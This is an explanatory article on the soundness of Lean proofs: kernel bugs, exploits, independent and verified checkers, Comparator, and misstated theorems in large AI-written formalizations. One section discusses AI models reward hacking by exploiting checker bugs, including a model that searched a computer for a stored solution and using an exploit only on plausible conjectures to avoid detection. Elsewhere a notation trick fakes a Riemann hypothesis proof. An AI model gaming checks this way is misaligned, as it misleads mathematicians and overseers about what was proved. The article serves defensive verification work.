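First, the kernel includes too much. In Lean, a user can define a type by listing the ways to build its members. The natural numbers, for example, consist of 0 and the successor of every natural number. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for such definitions, including complicated ones like a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. The Collatz disproof exploited an error in the code for these complicated cases.

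Isabelle's most common form derives such definitions from a few basic axioms instead. To construct the natural numbers, for example, it starts with an infinite set and takes the smallest subset that contains 0 and the successor of each of its members. The usual rules, such as induction, then become theorems. The code that carries out the construction sits outside the kernel, so a bug there can make a definition fail but cannot produce a false theorem. Paulson admits that the work is tedious. Borrowing Bertrand Russell's terms, he calls postulating the rules "theft" and deriving them "honest toil".

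Paulson's second objection is to storing proofs. Lean keeps a complete proof term, which another program can check later. Isabelle follows a design by Robin Milner in which a theorem is a protected kind of data that only the kernel's inference rules can create, so it can save memory by discarding the details of a proof as it goes. Paulson compares storing proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it breaks down too. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

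De Moura's postmortem, published two days after Paulson's post, defends independent checking without mentioning Paulson. The Collatz disproof needed two distinct bugs to get past both checkers, so de Moura concludes that the method still works if users keep both programs up to date. nanoda's rejection of the later exploits supports this. It is not quite the case Paulson asked for, because the researchers were already attacking the official kernel and did not need nanoda to know something was wrong. But a mathematician who received one of those false proofs would have caught it by running nanoda.

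Storing proofs has another advantage when an AI system writes them, because a checker can read the finished proof term without running any of the code that produced it. De Moura counts this separation among the main benefits of proof terms.

The objection to large kernels is harder to answer, and the developers have moved some way towards Paulson's position. On 17 August, Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, announced lean-inductive-models, a tool that builds complicated types from five basic ones and proves that the expected rules hold. It catches both exploits based on the order of comparisons. Breitner thinks critics exaggerated their doubts about the theory of these type definitions, since the difficulty was in the program's bookkeeping. Other developers are simplifying the logic and writing smaller kernels. A smaller kernel would reduce that bookkeeping but would not prevent a memory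 fault in the runtime.

Paulson does not claim that the alternatives are free of bugs, and people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too. For users whose main concern is soundness, he recommends the smaller systems HOL Light and HOL4, or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light that Kumar helped to write.

### Checking an exported proof in isolation

The developers first responded by making strict rechecking easier. Compiling an untrusted Lean file runs any programs its author put in it. For example, *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* describes how a file can change what the word `theorem` does, or write to the disk and alter Lean itself. A theorem that looks ordinary and has a check mark may therefore not have been proved.

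Version 4.35 of Lean includes a command, `lake check`, that separates the proof from this code:

1. It compiles the project in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to keep the project's code from affecting the rest of the computer.
2. It exports the definitions, statements and proof terms to a file that contains no executable code.
3. A program containing little more than the official kernel reads the file and checks every proof again.
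4. In the strictest mode, four further checkers do the same: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. The command also runs a version of the official kernel that is designed to stop when its memory becomes corrupted.

Isolation prevents attacks that reach into the checker's memory or replace its code, because an exported file can do neither. It does not help when the kernel's own rules have a gap, because the bad definition is then in the file. The Collatz bug therefore affected Comparator, while Hulin's did not. The defence against such a gap is another checker that does not share it. The Lean Kernel Arena, a website where anyone can submit a checker, now has 36 of them. Disagreements between them can reveal bugs that "neither would catch alone", according to a presentation by Lean.

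This process is harder with very large proofs. Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and his machine soon ran out of memory when he tried to compile it. He recounts on Xena that he could compile it only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, mentions another project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and says that the current way of using external checkers does not scale to developments of this size. People may therefore find it hardest to recheck the proofs they are least able to read.

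### Checkers with a proof of consistency

Testing cannot show that a checker has no bugs left, so Breitner wanted one with a mathematical proof that it never accepts a false statement. Carneiro's project to verify lean4lean had the same aim but was unfinished, and its proof did not yet cover the type definitions involved in the Collatz disproof.

Breitner's first attempt, begun with Claude on 30 July, was a checker that would justify each step as it ran, instead of being proved correct in advance. For instance, whenever it replaced one expression with another, it would prove in a simple version of set theory that both represent the same set. After a few weeks it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra proofs made it too slow for practical use, and Breitner abandoned it.

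He then turned to con-leche, a checker written in Lean. Claude wrote the program and its proof of consistency under Breitner's close supervision. According to de Moura, it is the first Lean kernel written in Lean to have such a proof. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, using 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

The proof interprets Lean's types as sets, following Carneiro's earlier model of Lean's logic. Each term becomes a member of the set for its type, and `False`, which should have no proofs, becomes the empty set. The theorem is that every collection of definitions and proofs con-leche accepts has such an interpretation. If con-leche accepted a proof of `False`, that proof would have to be a member of the empty set, which is impossible. The theorem therefore rules out the kind of programming mistake behind the Collatz disproof and any contradiction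 in the logic that con-leche implements.

The guarantee still depends on several assumptions:

- **The set theory is consistent.** Some such assumption is unavoidable, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, cites as reassurance Werner's 1997 translations between set theory and type theories like Lean's.
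- **The consistency proof is valid.** The official Lean kernel checked it, which looks circular. If that kernel had a bug, it could in principle have accepted a faulty proof about con-leche. The proof would have to trigger the bug, however, and other checkers can recheck it.
- **The consistency theorem says what people think it says.** It is a formal statement about a program, so a person has to read it and its definitions, as with any other theorem in Lean.
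- **The computer runs the program correctly.** The proof covers con-leche's source code, but not the compiler that turns the code into machine instructions, the runtime or the hardware.

The last assumption has already failed in other parts of Lean. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a memory bug in Lean's runtime that Ilunga's team at the security company Trail of Bits found with GPT-5.6. The team used the bug to make the editor show check marks beside a meaningless proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, although the kernel's logic was not at fault. Lean's portable Linux releases also used an old version of a library for arithmetic on large numbers, with bugs that could produce incorrect results in rare cases, according to Lean's August release notes. Lean now requires a newer version of the library.

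Con-ron, a Rust translation of con-leche, addresses part of this problem. Breitner used AI to write it, then used a verification tool called Aeneas to prove that it follows con-leche's checking algorithm. The two checkers use different compilers and runtimes, so a bug in Lean's compiler is unlikely to affect both. But they share an algorithm and its consistency proof, so running both adds little protection against an error in that proof.

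### Whether AI agents attack the checker

All the exploits with a known history came from people who were looking for bugs or demonstrating them. Breitner wrote on 3 December 2026 that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. He had seen only "publicity stunts" made to look as if an agent had been sneaky.

Breitner is well placed to hear about attacks on Lean, but AI companies do much of their training in private. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* raises the possibility that some of the bugs OpenAI reported were found through reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting a fault in the test instead of doing the task, rather than by researchers looking for them. Milder behaviour has been publicly documented. The model that Moalla and colleagues caught searching a computer for a stored solution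 was trying to avoid doing the proof, though it did not attack the kernel.

Training gives a model a strong incentive to use a kernel exploit if it ever finds one, even by accident. A misstated theorem yields undeserved reward on only one problem, but a proof of `False` yields it on every problem, so repeating that proof would earn more reward than any real mathematical skill.

This also makes careless cheating easy to detect. Developers would notice a prover that suddenly solved every problem, and they can include statements they know to be false among the problems. If the checker accepts a proof of one of these, either the checker has a bug or the statement does not mean what they thought. A model that used its exploit only on plausible conjectures would be harder to catch.

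Max and Thomas, who wrote *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, have bet $256 on whether a flawed AI-generated proof will pass Comparator and mislead experienced Lean programmers. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes such a proof of a significant result, at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss it, and the flaw takes at least 48 hours to emerge. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtle misstatement. Max expects models trained on Lean to cheat, as models trained with other automatic rewards have.

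Thomas, who writes Lean metaprograms, also expects some models to cheat but thinks the community would catch them sooner. An exploit usually has to call unusual functions that a text search can find, and experts can inspect the exported proof in many ways without running its code. For example, Lean rejects the malformed definition from the Collatz disproof when someone writes it as ordinary Lean code. Thomas worries more about an exploit hidden in an enormous proof, since a model can produce 100 million lines.

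### Comparing soundness bugs with misstated theorems

For now, misstatement is a greater risk to an announced result than kernel bugs, because misstatements arise by accident in ordinary translation work, while the known kernel exploits required deliberate effort. Buzzard found that OpenAI's release was missing main theorems, an omission that involved no bug in Lean.

Using more checkers does not protect against a misstated theorem, because every sound checker should accept a valid proof of it. Their agreement could even do harm if readers took it as evidence for the intended claim.

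Soundness bugs are also easier to repair than misstated theorems. Once the developers fix the kernel, anyone can rerun it on old proofs, and a proof that relied on the bug will fail. A person has to find and correct each misstated theorem separately.

The balance could change if models get better at attacking software faster than people can verify it, or if experts review statements much more carefully. Max and Thomas want mathematicians to be as suspicious of formal definitions as they would be of new axioms.

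## Procedures that fix the statement before a proof is accepted

The safest course is to fix the statement before the search begins, then have a program check that the finished proof proves exactly that statement. This works best when the statement is short and uses definitions that experts have already reviewed. Both conditions held for a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and the Lean community certified it within a day.

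### Four questions about a Lean proof

Buzzard's post on Xena recommends asking four questions before accepting a claim that Lean has checked a result:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

Question 1 needs a reader who understands the mathematics, while software can mostly answer the other three. Files can therefore pass every automatic test and still fail on question 1. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports an audit of the 26 Lean files behind a website that language models write. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the site went beyond what the files proved. Language models also did the audit's reading, so the count is approximate.

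The answer to question 2 can change over time. Two of the site's files compiled under older versions of Lean but failed under the newest one. A claim that code compiles should therefore include the Lean version, but only one of the site's 25 sets of instructions did.

### How Comparator matches a proof to a statement

Comparator, which now comes with Lean, answers question 3 and helps with question 4. As The Lean Language Reference explains, it compares a trusted file, called the challenge, with a submitted file, called the solution:

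1. Someone whom the users trust writes the challenge. It states the target theorems in Lean, with `sorry` in place of each proof. If solvers must also supply an answer, such as the set of numbers in an olympiad problem, the author leaves that definition as `sorry` too.
2. A person or an AI system submits the solution, which contains the same theorems with complete proofs. It may import any number of other files.
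3. Comparator compiles the solution in a sandbox and exports its statements, definitions and proof terms.
4. It compares each statement with the challenge, including every definition that the statement depends on, and rejects the solution if anything differs.
5. It rejects any proof that uses an axiom outside the permitted list, which excludes `sorry`.
6. Lean's kernel rechecks the exported proofs, and in the strictest mode several other kernels do so too.

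Here is a short example of the kind of cheating that step 4 prevents. Suppose the challenge asks for a proof of `RiemannHypothesis`, as Mathlib defines it, and someone submits this file:

```
import Mathlib
local notation "RiemannHypothesis" => True
theorem main : RiemannHypothesis := trivial
```

The second line makes the word `RiemannHypothesis` stand for `True`, a statement with a one-word proof. A reader who looked only at the last line would think the file proved the Riemann hypothesis. The kernel correctly accepts the proof because the statement it receives is `True`. Comparator rejects the file because the theorem in the challenge has a different statement.

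Comparator cannot check whether the challenge is faithful to the intended problem, so it would accept four zeros as a solution to the misstated claim about fourth powers. But with Comparator, people need to read and understand only the challenge and the definitions it uses, however long the solution is.

### The Riemann hypothesis, question by question

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note, but no prose proof. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a prose version ran past 250,000 pages and that Alpöge had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. Nobody could review the proof in the usual way,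 so confidence in the result had to come from the Lean code.

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement the Lean and Mathlib communities published the next day, answers Buzzard's four questions in turn and certifies the proof as correct.

**The statement.** Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. In slightly simpler notation, it reads:

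```
∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 → s ≠ 1 →
  (∀ n : ℕ, s ≠ -2 * (n + 1)) → s.re = 1 / 2
```

Under the definition, every complex number `s` at which the zeta function is 0 must have real part 1/2, except for the "trivial" zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the number 1. The condition for the trivial zeros uses `n + 1` because Lean's natural numbers start at 0. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean assigns one by convention, and excluding 1 keeps the truth of the statement from depending on that value. Since `s.re` is a real number, Lean treats `1 / 2` as a real number too and does not round it down to 0.

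A reader also has to trust the definition of `riemannZeta`. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes a project that developed the theory of this and related functions in Mathlib and used it to prove Dirichlet's theorem, that there are infinitely many primes in any arithmetic progression whose first term and step have no common factor. A serious mistake in the definitions would probably have obstructed that work.

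Another check came from a consequence of the hypothesis that is much easier to state. Robin's inequality is

$$\sigma(n) < e^{\gamma}\, n \ln \ln n \quad \text{for every whole number } n > 5040,$$

where $\sigma(n)$ is the sum of the divisors of $n$ and $\gamma \approx 0.577$ is Euler's constant. For $n = 10{,}080$, for example, the left side is 39,312 and the right side is about 39,877. Mathematicians have long known that this inequality is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Maier reports that Alpöge's proof, combined with an existing formalization, yields the inequality in Lean, and that the combined result passed a full Comparator run. Someone who distrusts Mathlib's zeta function can therefore read the formal version of the inequality instead, which needs only divisors, logarithms and one constant.

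Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files of the code compiled without errors on the day of the release. By the next day, dozens of people had compiled the code, and their exported proofs were identical.

The community wrote a separate file that states the theorem and imports only Mathlib. Comparator and a comparison mode in con-leche, the checker with a proof of consistency, both confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly this statement. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland also confirmed that the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files matched the official copies byte for byte, so nobody had altered the library.

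**The kernel.** Some of Alpöge's code skips the checks that Lean normally makes before a proof reaches the kernel, according to Maier. That is allowed, but it leaves the kernel as the only safeguard, so the volunteers ran several. Sutherland's page gives these results for the first day:

| Checker | Result |
|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel, one file at a time | Accepted all 175,187 files |
| nanoda | Accepted the exported proof in 28 minutes, on 80 threads |
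| con-leche, latest version | Accepted the exported proof in just over 3 minutes, on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | Accepted every file, five of them only after a rerun with a higher limit on steps |
| con-leche and con-ron, versions supplied with Lean 4.36 | Gave no verdict, because they did not support one of the proof's type definitions |

The official kernel took longer to check the whole exported proof because it uses a single thread. Maier still listed that run as unfinished on the morning of 22 November, although the joint statement had already included the kernel among the checkers that accepted the export. This discrepancy matters little in practice, because the official kernel had accepted every file separately and con-ron had by then also accepted the export.

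Most of this work took hours, and others can repeat it. Sutherland published the exported proof, which is about 62 gigabytes when unpacked. Anyone with roughly 100 gigabytes of memory can recheck it without compiling the original code.

### A one-line statement with 13 million lines of proof

Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has the same advantage. A correct statement fits on one line:

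```
∀ n ≥ 3, ∀ a b c : ℕ, a ≠ 0 → b ≠ 0 → c ≠ 0 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Buzzard's misstated version lacked only the three conditions that exclude 0, but the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is more than five times the size of Mathlib. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, dozens of Claude agents wrote the proof in 11 days and proved 30,300 intermediate theorems. Comparator confirmed that the final theorem matches the statement in Mathlib.

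Some intermediate theorems may differ from their counterparts in the literature, but this cannot affect the result. The kernel rejects any step that an intermediate theorem is too weak to support, and a proof that uses an unusual but sufficient theorem is still valid.

Buzzard had a five-year grant of £1 million to formalize the same theorem. He compiled Anthropic's code and ran the standard checking tool. The statement itself was short and already familiar, so he then looked for an exploit hidden somewhere in the code. He asked an agent to flag every line that was neither a definition nor part of a proof. It found about 100. He read them, and they defined a convenience tactic.

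### When the statement itself is long

Settling the statement is much harder when Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions. For the Hodge conjecture, one missing definition is the cycle class map, which links pieces of a geometric object to its topology. Comparator could ensure that a future proof matched the proposed Lean statement, but people would first have to decide whether the 10,000 lines of code it depends on were correct. Because the conjecture is open, they also have no proof of it to test the definitions against.

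Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company directed dozens of AI agents to formalize the proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The agents wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The original proof is about 15,000 pages long, spread over more than 500 articles. Buzzard regards the formal proof as the best evidence that the 5,600 lines of definitions beneath the statement are correct. The proof rules out a list that omits a real group, but not one that includes extra groups.

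Mistakes in the definition of "simple" are of the same two kinds. A definition that includes groups that are not simple makes the theorem false, so it has no proof, while one that excludes some simple groups makes the theorem weaker, and it may still have a proof.

As an invented example, suppose a long classification statement has an 80% chance of being right, a 10% chance of omitting a group and a 10% chance of including extra ones. A proof rules out the omission. But the statement could be proved whether or not it includes extra groups, so the chance that it does rises slightly, from 10% to about 11%.

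The length of the proof is some evidence against the crudest mistakes in the statement. If the list included every finite simple group by definition, the theorem would have a one-line proof, and the agents would probably have found it instead of writing 43 million lines. But if a single entry included a few extra groups, the agents would still have needed most of the original argument.

Test lemmas can catch these remaining mistakes. A test lemma is a known fact that a new definition should satisfy, such as that the Mathieu group $M_{11}$, the smallest sporadic group, is simple and has 7,920 elements. If a definition admitted a group that was not simple, nobody could prove such a lemma for it. A proof that every group on the list is simple would give the converse of the classification, and the two theorems together would show that the list contains exactly the finite simple groups. A person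 would still have to check that the definitions describe the groups explicitly instead of just requiring them to be simple.

Höhn (2026), in *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, constructs 15 of the 26 sporadic groups and eight infinite families, and proves the order and simplicity of each group. These constructions would test Axiom's definitions only after someone proved that Höhn's and Axiom's versions of each group agree.

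A failed proof attempt can also reveal a bad definition. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) used AI agents and human experts to translate a logic textbook into Lean. One of the book's rules lets a logician conclude that everything has a property after proving it for a variable $y$, provided that no assumption mentions $y$. An agent left out this condition, so assuming that $y$ is even would be enough to prove that every number is even.

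Lean accepted the definition because a definition of a rule does not have to describe sound reasoning. Agents then repeatedly failed to prove a later theorem and could not tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. A human expert had to find the missing condition. Mistakes that made statements too loose caused no failures that could reveal them, because later lemmas became trivial to prove.

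A failed proof can also point to a fault in the mathematical literature. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report that they had to take another route because of an issue in a published argument for one of the theorems the classification uses. So when an agent gets stuck, a person may need to examine the agent's work, the definitions and the source before deciding what to change.

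### Freezing the target before agents start

When an AI system writes both the statements and the proofs, it can make its task easier by changing a statement, even unintentionally. Developers have tried to prevent this by fixing the main statements early.

Pegden (2026), in *(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy*, describes Trellis, a system for translating research papers into Lean. In early experiments with simpler systems, one wrong definition deep in the code often spoiled every main theorem. Trellis therefore separates the work into stages:

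1. Agents write Lean versions of the paper's definitions and theorems, along with proofs in ordinary language.
2. A program works out which of these can affect the meaning of the main theorems.
3. A person reads and approves that selection.
4. Agents write the Lean proofs. If an agent wants to change an approved statement or definition, the program requires a new human review.

In one run, Trellis formalized a new paper by Domagoj Bradač on Ramsey numbers. The Ramsey number $r(s,k)$ is the smallest $n$ such that any network of $n$ points contains either $s$ points all joined to one another or $k$ points with no two joined. The finished code had 119 theorems and lemmas, 36 definitions and 12,854 lines. To know what the main theorem meant, a reader needed only its statement and two of the definitions. The run took about two days and used 35% of a ChatGPT Pro subscription's weekly allowance.

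Even two short definitions need careful reading. The formal Ramsey number uses `sInf`, the Mathlib operation that returns 0 when no number has the required property. The main theorem gives a lower bound: for every $s \geq 4$ there is a constant $c > 0$ such that

$$c\,\frac{k^{s-2}}{(\log k)^{2s-6}} \leq r(s,k) \quad \text{for every } k \geq 2.$$

If a mistake in the other definition made the property impossible to satisfy, $r(s,k)$ would be 0. The theorem would then be false, and so unprovable, because its left side is positive. The same mistake would make an upper bound trivially true. A test lemma that $r(3,3) = 6$ would expose the error in both cases.

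Other agents in Trellis judge whether each intermediate Lean statement matches its version in ordinary language. Their mistakes can waste work but cannot change the meaning of a main theorem that a person has already approved.

In *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), an agent approves the formal statements. Researchers supply the target theorems in ordinary language. One agent writes a Lean outline, and another compares each formal target with the researchers' version. The reviewing agent cannot edit the outline, and large-scale proving begins only after it has no remaining objections. Separate agents then write proofs and repair faults, and each can change only part of the code.

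LeanMarathon proved all seven target theorems from two papers on Erdős problems, along with the lemmas they needed, for 258 results. A commercial system that used a single agent failed on both papers after tens of hours. The two systems differ in many ways, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the early review contributed. The approval is also a judged score, and the reviewing agent can pass a misstated target, but it reviews the targets before the search begins, when trivialized statements are not yet overrepresented.

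In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) create problems about computer programs with AEGIS, which assigns the statements and the proofs to different agents. One agent writes a Lean statement about a program, sometimes a deliberately false one, such as a bound that is off by one. AEGIS then freezes the statement, and a proving system called EasyProver tries to prove or refute it. Comparator must accept the result. EasyProver proved 1,054 of 2,000 sampled statements, with a limit of 30 minutes for each.

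This arrangement stops the prover from choosing an easier statement. It also reveals some mistakes by the agent that writes the statements, because a statement that was meant to be true may be refuted. A trivial statement that was meant to be true would still pass, since the prover would prove it. AEGIS has a separate filter for trivial and vacuous statements. Ganguly and colleagues suggest using the same problems for training, with rewards for both agents. The filter would then matter more, because the writing agent could earn rewards with easy statements.

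Public collections separate writing statements from proving them on a larger scale. Contributors to Formal Conjectures write statements that other people's systems then try to settle, and a correction after one search benefits all later ones. One example is the misstated version of the Poincaré conjecture that h1 refuted. But a frozen statement can still be wrong, and a proof of the original version may not apply to the corrected one. Listing both versions separately, as the collection does for Erdős problem 124, makes clear which one a result settles.

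Lean's public benchmark, lean-eval, follows a similar procedure. People review each new problem before it joins the benchmark, and Comparator accepts or rejects the solutions automatically. The organizers want problems that rely mostly on Mathlib's definitions, with perhaps a page of additional material, so reviewers have little to read.

### Finding the definitions that matter

In a large project, a reviewer may not know which definitions affect the main theorem. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) describes a tool that finds them. Starting from a theorem, the tool collects everything that the statement mentions, then everything that appears in the type or body of each definition it finds. It ignores the proofs of theorems, because the kernel checks those and they cannot change what a statement means. It also leaves out Mathlib, which it treats as trusted.

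One theorem about Brownian motion, the mathematical model of random movement, depends on 227 items in its project, but only 14 of them can affect its meaning. Yanahama and Sannai tested the tool on selected theorems from six projects. On average, it removed more than 99% of the items for theorems about the distribution of primes, but only 27.3% in a project on digital signatures, which consists mostly of definitions. The tool is therefore least helpful for the statements that are hardest to review. These figures measure the number of items rather than reading time, and a single remaining definition could take an expert hours to understand.

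The logic textbook gives a better idea of how much expert time is needed. The experts spent about six person-months on it, dealt with more than 600 issues and rewrote roughly 30% of the major definitions, hidden assumptions and central theorems. The finished code has about 57,000 lines excluding proofs, so they covered around 9,500 lines per person-month. At that rate, one expert would need about two and a half weeks for the 5,600 lines beneath the classification of finite simple groups, and about a month for the 10,000 lines beneath the Hodge conjecture. These estimates are rough. They could be too low because sporadic groups are much harder to understand than textbook logic, or too high because the six person-months included repairs as well as reading.

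If Mathlib's reviewers checked the definitions, later projects would not have to check them again, but the reviewers already have a long queue. The Next Web reports around 3,000 open proposed changes to the library, with more than 600 awaiting review. Mathlib does not currently accept reviews by AI, and its human reviewers are reluctant to read AI-written code because most of what they receive is poor.
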